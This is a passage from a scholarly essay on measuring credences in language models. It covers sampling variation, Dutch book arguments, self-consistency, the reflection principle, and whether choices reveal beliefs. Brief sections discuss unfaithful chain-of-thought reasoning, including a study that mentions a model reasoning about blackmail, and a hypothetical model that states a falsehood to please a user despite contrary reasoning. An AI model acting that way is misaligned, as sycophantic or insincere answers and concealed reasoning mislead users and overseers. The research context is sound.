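Answers can also vary when the model has no doubt. A model asked to name a prime number below 20 may output 7, 13 or 17, and be equally sure that each is prime. Grouping the answers by meaning doesn't help, because their meanings differ. Their frequencies show which primes the model tends to pick. Variation is better evidence of uncertainty when the question has only one correct answer, as in the Fincher case, though even there it might come from the prompt or the settings.

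### Is the sampler part of the model?

Another objection is that the variation comes from the sampling procedure rather than the model. The network computes a distribution over tokens, and a separate program uses random numbers to pick one. With different random numbers, the same network would give different answers. Hofweber and colleagues base strength of belief on the model's internal probabilities, which fits this view. If so, counting answers is a slow way to measure something the network has already computed.

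The usual reply is that people deal with the whole deployed system, including the sampler. They read the sampled text, and each sampled token becomes part of the input for the next one. This matters most to a behaviourist, who needs something that makes choices. The network alone never chooses between "Yes" and "No", so the behaviourist has to study it together with its sampler. On this view, changing the temperature can change the system's credences, because it creates a system that behaves differently.

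Even if the sampler belongs to the system, the frequency of a choice need not be a credence. Suppose a system is offered, 100 times, a $30 bet that pays $100 if A is true, and accepts it 64 times. A behaviourist who requires consistent choices would say that the system has no settled credence in A. One who allows for some randomness would infer that the system values the bet at somewhat more than $30, so its credence in A is somewhat above .30, rather than .64.

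### The mode, the mean and a single draw

We can also repeatedly sample the confidence a model reports. Keeling and Street imagine asking a model 100 times how confident it is that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. If its most frequent report is 95% and nearly all the others are between 93% and 97%, they think it plausible that its credence is around 95%. They see this as the same principle as counting "yes" answers. But the share of "yes" answers is supposed to be the credence itself, whereas the variation in reports is noise around the credence, so a model with a credence of .95 could say "95%" every time.

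A single report can be noisy. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), a model's reported confidence in its answers correlated at only .63 with the confidence it reported in the same answers in a second run. However, the prompt in the second run supplied the answers, so sampling was not the only difference between the runs.

If the reports differ, we can take the most common one (the mode), a single draw, or the average (the mean). The choice matters a great deal in an example from Goldstein, where A and B are propositions that can't both be true. In separate sessions, someone asks a model how likely A is, how likely B is, and how likely "A or B" is. Each answer comes from one of three estimates, which the model uses with probabilities .4, .3 and .3.

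| | Probability of using it | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate 1 | .4 | .30 | .40 | .70 |
| Estimate 2 | .3 | .10 | .20 | .30 |
| Estimate 3 | .3 | .20 | .10 | .30 |
| Most common report | | .30 | .40 | .30 |
| Mean report | | .21 | .25 | .46 |

Each estimate is coherent, because its numbers for A and B add up to its number for "A or B", but the most common reports taken together are incoherent. The most common reports for A and for B come from estimate 1. The most common report for "A or B" is .30, because estimates 2 and 3 both give that number and their combined weight is .6, compared with .4 for estimate 1.

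Goldstein turns this into a betting loss by asking the model for the price at which it would be equally willing to buy or sell a bet that pays $100. If the model always gives its most probable answer, it will buy a bet on A for $30 and a bet on B for $40, and sell a bet on "A or B" for $30. These trades leave it $40 down whatever happens. If A or B turns out to be true, it wins $100 on one bet and pays out $100 on another, and if neither is true, none of the bets pays out.

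The means avoid this loss, because averaging preserves addition. If $w_i$ is the probability of using estimate $P_i$, then

$$\sum_i w_i P_i(A \text{ or } B) = \sum_i w_i P_i(A) + \sum_i w_i P_i(B)$$

At the mean prices, the model would pay $21 + $25 for the first two bets and receive $46 for the third.

Goldstein is only partly right that single draws make a model even less coherent than always giving the most probable answer. Two sessions give different prices for A 66% of the time, so a bookmaker can sell the model a bet in one session and buy it back for less in another. But the model's combined loss on the three bets is smaller. Three separately drawn prices add up correctly only about 17% of the time, but a bookmaker who sees them before choosing sides can guarantee a profit of only about $20 on average, half the loss from always giving the most probable answer. Using the mean of 100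 draws for each price reduces the bookmaker's profit to about $2.

Majority votes on yes-or-no questions have the same weakness as the mode. In another of Goldstein's examples, a model says "yes" to A with probability .4, to B with .4, and to "A or B" with .8. Its most common answers are "no", "no" and "yes", which can't all be correct, even though the frequencies are coherent.

Real models vary widely in how incoherent they are in this way. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, asked 15 models in separate sessions for the probabilities of 14 related events, such as a stock's return the next day falling within a certain range. They then calculated the largest profit a bookmaker could guarantee per dollar staked. All 15 models were incoherent, as Goldstein predicted, but the profit averaged only about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, the most coherent model, and 19.9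 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. For comparison, Goldstein's example loses $40 on $300 of stakes, or 13.3 cents per dollar.

By this measure, the average of several sets of forecasts is no more incoherent than the separate sets are on average. Bets that guarantee a profit against the average prices earn the same guaranteed profit, on average, against the separate sets, and a bookmaker who can choose new bets for each set will do at least as well. But Andrews and Sarkar found that irrelevant details in the prompt could increase incoherence tenfold, so some of the incoherence probably comes from the wording and would remain after averaging over repeats of the same prompt.

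The draws also have to be separate. Jhang asked models for five estimates in one reply, each with a weight, and took the weighted mean. When asked how likely it was that a keen birdwatcher called Tomasz drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a local birdwatching club, one model gave five estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted mean of 1.925%. It said 2% when asked for a single number. On problems with a known correct probability, asking for weights as well as estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points. Almost all of that increase came from changes in the estimates themselves, since using the weights instead of a plain average of the same estimates changed the error by only about 0.05 points.

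Goldstein bases the case for the mean on how a person should treat uncertainty about chances. Someone with credences of .4, .3 and .3 that the three estimates give the true chances should have a credence of .21 in A, the weighted average. This reasoning fits if the model is undecided between rival estimates and its reports represent them, but it fits less well if some of the reports are slips. Suppose a model reports 99% in 90 sessions and 1% in ten others where it misread the question. The mean is 89.2%, but 99% better describes its confidence. So we can't choose between the mode and the mean without some idea of why the reports vary.

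### What the example assumes

The means in Goldstein's example are coherent only because the model uses the three estimates with the same probabilities for every question. Goldstein calls the general requirement semantic coherence. The probabilities of a model's answers must depend on the propositions it is asked about and relate to each other as those propositions do. If the model used the estimates with probabilities .2, .5 and .3 when asked about "A or B", its mean report would be .38 instead of .46, and it would lose $8 even if it bet at its mean prices.

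Goldstein argues that training favours semantic coherence, since people who accept A mostly also accept "A or B", and a model that didn't reflect this pattern would predict their writing less well. But models are sensitive to rewording, which shows that they often lack semantic coherence. Goldstein treats semantic coherence as a condition that an ideally rational model would meet.

The example also works only if the model is uncertain enough that no single estimate has a probability of .5 or more, and if the less likely estimates agree about "A or B" while disagreeing about A and about B. If the model used estimate 1 with probability .6, its most common reports would be .30, .40 and .70, which are coherent. Goldstein expects models to be uncertain enough, because they learn from text in which people give many different numbers and because training penalises extreme predictions.

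Post-training can undo this. Suppose a developer has the model report a probability $x$ for A and penalises it by the squared difference between $x$ and the outcome, which is 1 if A is true and 0 if not. This penalty, like log loss, is a proper scoring rule, so a model with a credence of .21 in A minimises its expected penalty by reporting .21.

Enough training of this kind would lead the model to write "21%" every time, so the mode, the mean and a single draw would be the same. Goldstein accepts that such a model is conceivable but thinks it runs against the spirit of next-word prediction. That may be true of base models, but developers do train models on the numbers the models report. *ConfTuner* (2025), for instance, aims to train a model to give the highest probability to the confidence report that best matches whether its answer is correct. There is a good case for treating the mode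 as the credence of a model trained this way.

Finally, Goldstein assumes separate sessions. In a single conversation, the model's earlier answers are part of its input, so after outputting 30% for A and 40% for B, it can output 70% for "A or B". But its answers may then depend on the order of the questions. If the first question is about A, the most common answer is 30%. If the first question is about "A or B", the most common answer is also 30%, which rules out estimate 1, and the model can then output only 10% or 20% for A.

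Both conversations are coherent, but they assign different probabilities to A. Goldstein suggests that each conversation might count as a separate agent, with beliefs that form as it answers. If so, asking the same question in 100 fresh sessions is more like polling 100 agents than measuring the credence of one. Goldstein also doubts that token probabilities can play the role of beliefs, but the betting example doesn't depend on that.

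## Should the number be taken before or after the model reasons?

Suppose the model in the 391 example writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers. In 80% of its chains it tries 17, finds that 391 = 17 × 23, and then gives "yes" a probability of .01. In the other 20% it stops at 13, finds no divisor, and gives "yes" a probability of .90. To get the overall probability that it ends with "yes", we average over every chain $r$ it might write, weighted by how likely it is to write that chain:

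$$\sum_r P(r \mid s)\,P(A \mid s, r) = .8 \times .01 + .2 \times .90 = .188$$

This is the marginal answer probability. When the same model answers without reasoning, its normalised yes-probability for "391 is prime" is .643, whereas with reasoning it strongly favours "no".

The two numbers don't have to be equal, even though the formula looks like the law of total probability, because .643 applies when the reply begins with the answer and .188 applies when it begins with reasoning.

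Nobody can list every chain, so researchers estimate the average by sampling. They can let the model write 100 chains, take one answer after each, and find the fraction that are "yes". Or they can record the probability of "yes" at the end of each chain and take the mean. Both estimates converge on .188. With 100 chains, the typical error is .039 for the first method and .036 for the second. The second method is only slightly more accurate because it removes just the randomness in the final answer, and 83% of the variance in the answers comes from the chains.

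### Self-consistency

Averaging over chains of reasoning comes from a method for getting better answers. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write 40 chains for each question and chose the most common answer. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM from 56.5% to 74.4%.

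They also tried weighting each sampled answer by the probability of the text that led to it, which gave an accuracy of only 59.9%. This weighting counts each chain's probability twice, since likely chains already turn up more often in the sample, and so it moves the result away from the marginal probability. If one chain has a probability of .6 and the only other chain has .4, weighting gives them expected shares of about .69 and .31.

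A majority vote also discards the number that might be a credence. In the 391 example, the result would be "no" whether that number was .188 or .45. The vote shares also depend on the sampling settings. Wang and colleagues sampled from PaLM at a temperature of 0.7 and only from the top 40 tokens, so their shares estimate the average for those settings, not for a temperature of 1.

Self-consistency is still widely used, but it now adds little on the older tests. Loo (2025), in *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 98% of a set of mathematics problems with one reasoning chain and 99.6% with 15. On harder questions, voting can lower accuracy. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) points out that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, more samples make that answer more likely to win the vote. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency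 Never Notices*, cites results for two models on difficult science questions, where voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% and 65.7% of the problems.

These failures don't count against the average as a measure of belief, since a believer can be wrong. Althoubi's own experiment, which bears more directly on belief, compared two sizes of Qwen3, each with reasoning switched on and off and its weights unchanged. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made it more likely that two wrong answers to the same problem would agree. For the smaller model on one set of mathematics problems, the probability rose from .379 to .509. Wrong answers that agree look more like a settled mistake than like guessing, though a habit could have the same effect.

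### The answer after one chain

In the 391 example, every chain ends with the probability of "yes" at .01 or .90, neither of which is near .188. Real models can end with even more extreme probabilities. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) warns that final-answer probabilities can be "heavily saturated" after long reasoning, so for two sets of questions it measured them 95% of the way through the chain.

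Some of this certainty is agreement with the text the model has already written. If a chain ends with "so 391 is prime", "yes" is the natural next word. The same is true if the chain ends with "I haven't tried 17, but I'll say it's prime", so "yes" could get .99 even though the chain expresses doubt. In *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026), models that handle both images and text reasoned and answered several times in one conversation, with their earlier answers still in the context. The first answer had some uncertainty, but the later ones were close to certain.

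Althoubi found that for the smaller Qwen3 model, correct answers tended to have higher final-answer probabilities than errors when reasoning was off, but lower ones when it was on. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) got better calibration on mathematics questions by computing a score from the whole reasoning chain instead of the answer alone. But the best scores were often length-normalised, so predictable wording can inflate them.

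One could instead ask the model how confident it is once it has finished. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to report their confidence both before and after reasoning. It scored the first report against the model's success rate on the question, and the second against whether that attempt succeeded. For 391, the first target would be .812, and the second would be 1 after a "no" and 0 after a "yes". On a set of mathematics problems, the method cut a small model's calibration error by 52.5% compared with the best method that used a single report.

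The model's report before reasoning is a forecast of whether it will get the right answer, which is different from a credence that 391 is prime. Someone with a pencil and paper may be 99% sure that she can find out whether 391 is prime, but have a credence of .5 that it is prime because she has no idea what she will find.

### When the immediate answer should equal the average

Before she starts, she expects to end up near 1 or near 0, with equal probability, so the average of her possible later credences is .5, the same as her present one. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a norm that requires this match, the reflection principle. If $C_0$ is someone's credence now and $C_1$ is her credence later, then

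$$C_0(A \mid C_1(A) = x) = x$$

In words, on the supposition that she will later have credence $x$ in A, her credence in A now should be $x$. By the law of total probability, her present credence is then the average of the later ones, weighted by how likely she now thinks each of them is:

$$C_0(A) = \sum_x C_0(C_1(A) = x)\; x$$

Suppose the model expects its reasoning to lead to a credence of .01 with probability .8 and .90 with probability .2. The principle then requires an immediate credence of .188. If its immediate credence were .643, the model would pay up to $64.30 for a bet that returns $100 if 391 is prime, even though it expects to value that bet at $18.80 on average after reasoning.

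Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, defends a weaker version, which requires only that a present opinion lie within the range of opinions one might come to have. If a weather forecaster says in the evening that the chance of rain is 50%, but every possible set of overnight data would lead to a morning forecast below 20%, something is wrong with the forecaster's procedures. The model's .643 passes this weaker test because it lies between .01 and .90.

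The stronger principle doesn't show that .643 is a mistake, because its weights are the agent's own expectations, whereas the marginal answer probability uses the actual probabilities of the chains. A model that hasn't yet reasoned may not know that it finds the factors 80% of the time. It could then satisfy the principle at .643 by expecting its reasoning to favour "yes".

The principle also fits poorly with arithmetic. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* accepts van Fraassen's argument for an agent who has a fixed set of possibilities and learns by ruling some of them out. Factoring 391 rules out none of them, because a fully coherent agent would have credence 0 that 391 is prime both before and after factoring it. So the argument doesn't cover an agent that can learn something by factoring 391.

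A more limited model might be unable to distinguish between the 24 numbers near 391 that are not divisible by 2, 3, 5 or 7. Seventeen of them are prime, so before reasoning it gives each a 17/24 probability, about .708, of being prime. It then reasons perfectly and ends at 1 for the 17 primes and 0 for the other seven. The average across the set is still .708, but for 391, every chain moves the probability from .708 to 0. An immediate answer can therefore be as good as possible without calculation and still differ from the average over chains for every number in the set.

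A gap on one question proves little, so a test needs many questions. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado et al., 2025) tests whether the change in a model's opinion during reasoning can be predicted from its starting opinion. The score is the slope of a line fitted to the changes against the starting opinions. For example, if opinions that start at .7 rise by .1 on average and opinions that start at .3 fall by .1, the slope is .2/.4, or .5. Under the reflection principle, the expected slope is zero. The paper reports that models tended to move further in the direction they already leaned on forecasting questions, debates about values and decisions about academic papers.

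They had a second model judge how confident the text sounded at the beginning and at the end, rather than using answer probabilities. A chain of reasoning with cautious wording at the start and firm wording at the end would produce a positive slope even if the model's credence never changed. But on forecasting questions, higher scores also went with less accurate predictions, so cautious wording at the start probably isn't the whole explanation.

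If reasoning does entrench first impressions, there is less reason to defer to the average over chains. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, describes the original principle as being about learning and other favourable changes of opinion. Ulysses, by contrast, knew that the sirens' song would change his judgement for the worse, so he had himself tied to the mast. *Bayesian Conditioning, the Reflection Principle, and Quantum Decoherence* (2011) also notes that someone who violates the principle is incoherent, but that the principle doesn't show how to remove the incoherence.

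The average over chains, by contrast, can't violate the formula, because its expected next value always equals its present value by the law of total probability. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) cut chains off partway and had models continue them many times. With enough continuations, we could calculate the average probability of "yes" at every point in a chain. In the 391 example, the average starts at .188 and moves to .01 when the model writes down the factors, or to .90 when it gives up at 13. The average would satisfy the formula however badly the model reasoned, so satisfying it is no evidence that the average is a rational credence.

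### The model or the instance

If every finished chain ends near .01 or .90, it is unclear who or what would have a credence of .188. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder measured how much a model's opinion depends on the particular chain. They gave 30 cases in each of three fields to Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. The models had to judge whether a patient had chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly a werewolf, and which of two conditions in a survey experiment would produce the higher average result.

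For each case, the model wrote five chains of reasoning in response to a prompt that didn't ask for a number. It then continued from each chain five times and reported a probability each time, which made 750 reports per model and field. About half of the variance in the reports on a case came from the choice of chain. If the reports on one patient had a standard deviation of .10, the standard deviation due to the chain would be about .07, and so would the standard deviation of reports that followed the same chain. The prompt that asked for the probability also asked for reasoning first, so some of the remaining variance probably comes from reasoning too.

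Smolin and Wilder then used 20 reasoning chains per case and asked 16 questions after each, some about probabilities and some about decisions. Answers given after one chain generally predicted the other answers after that chain better than they predicted answers after a different chain, but they usually predicted those better than chance too. So a model's answers about a case depend a good deal on something its runs share before their reasoning diverges.

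This matters for whose credence we are trying to measure. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) consider several things that might have the beliefs, if anything does. One is the model, defined by its weights. Another is the virtual instance, the model as it runs in a single conversation. They also propose two views based on personas, the stable characters that a model can adopt, such as the helpful assistant. On the first view, a mind lasts as long as one persona is active in a conversation. On the second, a mind consists of the mechanisms behind a persona, wherever that persona appears.

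Beckmann and Butlin argue that the virtual instance is a better candidate than the model. An instance stores results computed on earlier tokens and uses them to process later ones. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude began the line ending in that word. Such states carry plans and something like beliefs from one token to the next, so successive steps share more than the text.

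If the instance is the believer, 100 finished chains of reasoning about whether 391 is prime produce 100 believers. About 80 are nearly certain that it isn't prime, and about 20 are fairly confident that it is. None of them has a credence of .188, which describes only the group.

The average is a better candidate for the credence if the model itself is the believer, since it summarises what the model tends to conclude. But one objection to this view, which Beckmann and Butlin take from Chalmers, is that a model's weights don't change during a conversation. If the credence belonged to the weights, finding the factors of 391 would not change it. The second persona view has a similar difficulty, because the same mind would be nearly certain that 391 isn't prime in one conversation and fairly confident that it is prime in another.

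Before any reasoning, every instance has processed the same question and computed the same numbers. Each would answer "yes" with probability .643 if it had to answer immediately and .188 if it could reason first. For a mentalist, .643 is the better candidate for what the instance believes at that point, because someone who would discover with ten minutes' work that 391 isn't prime doesn't already believe that it isn't.

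A behaviourist could reply that .643 is an artefact of interrupting the model. If the system always reasons before it acts, the immediate answer never affects what it does. That is a good reason to ignore it when predicting such a system, but it doesn't make .188 the system's opinion before it reasons. After it reasons, the relevant state is that of the instance with its finished chain of reasoning, even if the final-answer probability exaggerates that instance's certainty.

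### How much reasoning?

The average also depends on how much the model may write. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) defines the reasoning budget as the maximum number of tokens a model may use for reasoning before it answers. With a budget of zero, the average is the probability of "yes" in the immediate answer, which is .643 in the 391 example. Suppose a small budget lets the model test divisors only up to 13. Every chain then ends without finding a divisor, and the average rises to .90. With the larger budget assumed above, the average is .188.

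A larger reasoning budget doesn't reliably make a model's confidence more accurate either. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) found that more reasoning improved accuracy and, on average, calibration, but made models more confident in the answers they still got wrong. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash had to fill in missing confidence labels on statements about climate science. Its labels were too high by 6% with no reasoning and by 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. Reasoning inflated its estimates of the correct labels, which is not quite the same as making it more confident in its own answers.

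Hiremath and Hiremath report that calibration changed unevenly with the budget, but their figures are hard to interpret. They say that a small Llama model had a calibration error of only .015 at the largest budget, and also that its confidence exceeded its accuracy by more than .25 at every budget. These figures can't both be right for the same set of answers, because expected calibration error is never smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy.

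Letting the model stop by itself would avoid an arbitrary budget. Althoubi cites research in which forcing a model to continue past its natural stopping point made its answers more varied and less accurate, which is a reason to stop there. But that point depends partly on training. A developer who rewarded short replies might get a model that stops at 13 more often, and the average for 391 would rise even though the model was no worse at division.

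### Unfaithful reasoning

Researchers call a model's written reasoning unfaithful when it leaves out something that influenced the answer. Macar and colleagues studied this using multiple-choice questions with a hint that suggested a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They chose 40 questions on which the hint made a DeepSeek model at least 10 percentage points more likely to give the suggested answer. For each question, they took a chain of reasoning that reached that answer without mentioning the hint.

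They then removed the hint from the prompt, gave the model the opening sentences of the chain, and had it finish the chain 100 times. The more sentences they kept, the more often the model ended with the suggested answer, and the rise was usually gradual. They conclude that the hint had slightly biased many steps. For example, the word "Wait", which often comes before a model reconsiders, was 30% less frequent in chains written with a hint.

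The average over chains doesn't require faithful reasoning. It depends on how likely the model is to write each chain and on which answer follows, and neither changes if the text omits the real cause of the answer. When the hint is in the prompt, the average includes its influence, as it should. A person who unknowingly defers to a professor still becomes more confident in the professor's answer.

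But the chains have to be the model's own. When Macar and colleagues inserted handwritten sentences into a model's reasoning about whether to blackmail someone, the final decision changed little. Sentences with a similar meaning had much larger effects when they were sampled from the model at that point. So the answer a model gives after a chain someone else wrote may be a poor guide to what it would conclude from its own reasoning.

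Faithfulness matters more when we treat agreement between chains as a sign of careful thought. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) raises the possibility that a model's answer is already settled before it reasons, and that the explanation is made up afterwards. If so, a hundred chains that agree would all be justifications of the same judgement, and averaging them would add nothing to the answer the model gives without reasoning.

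The average fails as a measure of belief if the final answer is insincere. Suppose a user says that 391 is prime. The model's reasoning shows that 391 = 17 × 23, but the model still answers "yes" because its training rewarded agreement with the user. If this happens in every chain, the marginal probability of "yes" is close to 1, although the reasoning supports a credence close to 0.

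## Which number does the work of belief in the model's choices?

Suppose a model has found the factors of 391 but still says that 391 is prime to please a user. A bet might reveal that the model doesn't believe its answer. The bet could gain the model two points if 391 is prime and lose it one point if it isn't. If the model otherwise chooses options that gain points but declines this bet, its choice fits the factors in its reasoning better than it fits its answer.

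Beliefs guide action by combining with desires. Someone who wants to stay dry takes an umbrella if she expects rain, while someone who likes getting wet leaves it at home because of the same belief. For bets, we can work out exactly how the two combine. If a bet gains $r$ points when 391 is prime and loses one point when it isn't, a person with credence $c$ expects to gain

$$c\,r - (1-c) = c(r+1) - 1$$

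points on average. If she wants as many points as possible, she should accept when $c$ is above $1/(r+1)$. This threshold is 33.3% for $r = 2$, 20% for $r = 4$, 10% for $r = 9$ and 5% for $r = 19$.

The model in the 391 example has a normalised yes-probability of .643 and a marginal answer probability of .188. It should accept all four bets if its credence is .643, but only the two that gain 9 and 19 points if its credence is .188. Its choices are therefore evidence about which number, if either, functions as a belief.

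### Four conditions on a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions that an internal state of a language model should meet to count as a belief:

- accuracy: on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer, the state mostly matches the truth;
- coherence: the state roughly obeys logic and the axioms of probability, and rewording a sentence doesn't change it;
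- uniformity: the same way of reading the state works on every subject;
- use: the model uses the state as one uses a belief, to work out what to write.

Each condition can be met to a greater or lesser degree, and neither accuracy nor coherence is enough on its own. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested a probe, a small separate program that reads a network's internal numbers and estimates whether a sentence is true. It was right more than 80% of the time on common facts. When they added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", its accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%, so it had probably detected something that correlates with truth only in sentences without "not". Coherence is not enough because many other properties, such as being true in some imaginary world, have the same logic as truth.

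The use condition concerns action. In one of their examples, a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella and not a newspaper. Researchers could alter the internal state that seems to mark "umbrellas help keep people dry" as true. If the model then recommended the newspaper, this would be evidence that the state had been guiding its advice. But the condition is hard to test in general, because the effect of a belief depends on the model's goals. More true beliefs would help both an honest model and a deceptive one achieve their goals, but the two models would write different things.

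Herrmann and Levinstein wrote these conditions for states inside the network, partly because they think a model's behaviour is poor evidence of its beliefs. For instance, a model can't receive money offered for good forecasts, and may not want any. We can still apply the conditions to numbers calculated from a model's outputs. For example, a temperature fitted separately to each subject would violate uniformity, and a yes-probability that changes with the wording of the question would violate coherence.

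### Do token probabilities leave out desire?

Goldstein argues that token probabilities don't play the role of beliefs. A person's beliefs and desires together determine how attractive each possible action seems to her, and she picks one that seems attractive. A language model outputs a token because the token is probable, and desire plays no part in the choice.

We can't treat the probabilities as measures of attractiveness to answer this question, because probability and attractiveness combine by different rules. Suppose A has a probability of .2 and is worth 10 points, B has a probability of .3 and is worth 20 points, and they can't both be true. The probability of "A or B" is the sum, .5, but its expected value is the probability-weighted average of 10 and 20, which is 16 points.

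Goldstein is right about how the sampler picks a token, but the probabilities it uses may already depend on beliefs and desires. In a standard economic model of slightly random choice, the log-odds of accepting a bet are proportional to its expected gain:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{accept})}{P(\text{decline})} = \frac{c(r+1) - 1}{\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how random the choice is. For $r = 2$ and $\beta = .5$, someone with a credence of .188 accepts with probability .295, and someone with a credence of .643 accepts with probability .865. If a network's probabilities for "accept" and "decline" followed this formula, its outputs would depend on a belief and a desire for points, even though the sampler used only token probabilities.

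Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, count agents that choose this way as near-rational. Their definition also covers agents that weigh expected utility against a penalty for departing from a default policy, a kind of trade-off that many post-training methods build in.

In this example, the token probability of "accept" is .295 and the credence is .188. Goldstein's objection therefore applies to treating an action's probability as a belief, but not to treating a belief as one of the things that determine that probability. Answering "yes" is also an action. If training rewarded agreeable answers, the probability of "yes" combines a belief with something like a desire to agree, so the credence would have to be some other quantity that contributes to that probability.

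Goldstein concedes that this part of the objection is not decisive in principle, because a network could develop credences and utilities in its inner layers and use them to set its token probabilities. But the network's outputs would still be incoherent, Goldstein adds, as when a model takes three bets that together lose money whatever happens. This incoherence matters less if a believer needs to be only moderately coherent. Goldstein accepts that view as possible, since people's choices are often incoherent too.

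Interpretationists could describe a model as maximising expected value with some noise. Goldstein thinks a better explanation of its behaviour is that it follows its token probabilities. This is true of every model, but it predicts little. One has to run the model on the exact prompt to find the token probabilities, and those probabilities don't indicate what the model will do when the stakes change. An explanation that uses beliefs and payoffs should predict this in advance, and researchers have tested whether it does.

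### Predicting choices from one number

For *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder gave nine models 500 cases in each of three fields: kidney disease, Werewolf and survey experiments. They asked 16 questions about every case. For three of these, the model had to give a likelihood as a number, a verbal rating such as "somewhat likely", or a range of probabilities. For another, it had to make a plain decision, such as whether to screen the patient for kidney disease.

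The other 12 questions presented decisions in three ways, each at four levels of risk. At one level, for instance, the model had to decide:

- whether to screen the patient, if it should do so when the probability of disease is at least 10%;
- whether to accept a bet that gains 9 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise;
- whether to screen the patient, if missing a case costs 9 times as much as screening a healthy person.

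For an agent that maximises its average payoff, this bet and the choice to screen are the same decision. The threshold for the bet is 10%, as calculated above, and screening is worthwhile if $9c > 1 - c$, which also gives a threshold of 10%.

Smolin and Wilder then assumed that a single hidden number $z$, between 0 and 1, lies behind all 16 responses to a case. In their statistical model, the reported probability varies randomly around $z$, and the probability $p$ of choosing to screen, bet or vote against a player depends on $z$ as follows:

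$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = a + b\,\log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad b > 0$$

Every decision question has its own $a$ and $b$, which are the same for all cases in a field. Suppose $b$ is 2 and $a$ is set so that the model is equally likely to choose either option when $z$ is .2. It then recommends screening with probability .165 when $z$ is .1 and .746 when $z$ is .3. The 16 responses to a case share only $z$, so $z$ must account for the correlation among them.

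If $b$ must be positive, a higher $z$ always makes the model more willing to screen. Without a restriction like this, a single number could encode any behaviour, and a good fit would not be evidence about belief.

Smolin and Wilder fitted the statistical model on some of the cases and tested it on others. They inferred $z$ from a language model's answers about likelihood and used it to predict the model's decisions, then inferred $z$ from the decisions to predict the answers. They measured success by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order. Guessing gives .5. Capable language models scored between about .8 and .95, and weak ones scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or allowing more flexible curves hardly changed the results, so one number was enough.

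A number can predict decisions without being a belief. If a model always recommended screening for older patients, the patient's age would predict its decisions well. Smolin and Wilder therefore also fitted the curves on two of the three framings and predicted choices in the third. They did the same with the three fields. For the most capable models, the predictions were still accurate. To pass this test, the number has to relate correctly to stated probabilities and payoffs, even in a field not used for the fitting. A patient's age doesn't, because an age of 70 can't be compared with a threshold of 10%.

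These results also weaken Goldstein's objection. When the stated costs changed, the strongest model's decisions about the same cases changed much as the new costs required. The costs came from the prompt, so the model was acting on the user's desires, just as a broker combines her own beliefs with a client's desires when she buys shares for him. A number can therefore guide decisions as a belief does, whether or not the model has desires of its own.

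However, every prompt included an instruction to reason first. A model may therefore write that the risk is about 12%, note that this is above 10%, and recommend screening. In that case, the belief and the goal would combine in the written text, and the number that functions as the belief would be one the model had written. This would be a reason to identify the model's credence with its reported confidence.

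Smolin and Wilder caution that models don't necessarily decide by producing the same probability and applying the stated rule to it. Weaker models' thresholds depended on the framing and were often higher for bets. For example, a model whose threshold is 50% where it should be 33.3% would report a probability of 40% and still decline the bet. Its choice would conflict with its report, though the same belief could lie behind both. (A person who dislikes risk might do the same.)

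Mismatches like this may explain some of the results in Pal and colleagues' *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025). Yamin and colleagues describe the paper as a test of whether models bet in the direction of their beliefs, and Smolin and Wilder cite it for the view that models' actions are inconsistent with their reports. A belief can still guide choices when the threshold is wrong, as long as the model becomes more willing to bet as its confidence rises.

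Smolin and Wilder used the same data to find that, for the best models, one reported probability achieves over 90% of the inferred belief's predictive performance. They predicted each of the other 15 responses twice, once from the reported probability alone and once from all 16 responses except the one they were predicting. They then compared how far each concordance was above .5. If the two concordances were .90 and .94, the ratio would be .40/.44, or 91%.

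However, none of the 16 responses was a token probability, so the result shows that reported confidence is a good guide to a capable model's choices, but not that it is a better guide than the yes-probability.

### Do choices reveal more than reports?

If a reported probability sums up everything a model believes about an outcome, the model's choices should carry no further information about that outcome. Suppose a model reports a 30% probability of heart disease for each of 100 patients. Asked separately for a diagnosis, it calls 40 of them ill and 60 healthy. If 20 of the 40 turn out to be ill but only 10 of the 60, the model has some information about the patients that is missing from its reported probabilities.

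Yamin and colleagues turned this into a test that doesn't require the reports to be accurate. If 60 of the 100 patients the model gave a 30% chance of being ill were in fact ill, its reports would be badly calibrated. But the model would still pass the test if illness was equally common among the patients it called ill and those it called healthy.

The test also doesn't require knowing the model's preferences. A near-rational agent's choices depend on the patient only through its belief, apart from random variation unrelated to the outcome. Yamin and colleagues do assume that the agent's preferences depend only on its action and the outcome. If they could also depend on the patient's other details, we could explain any set of diagnoses by the agent's preferences alone, without mentioning beliefs.

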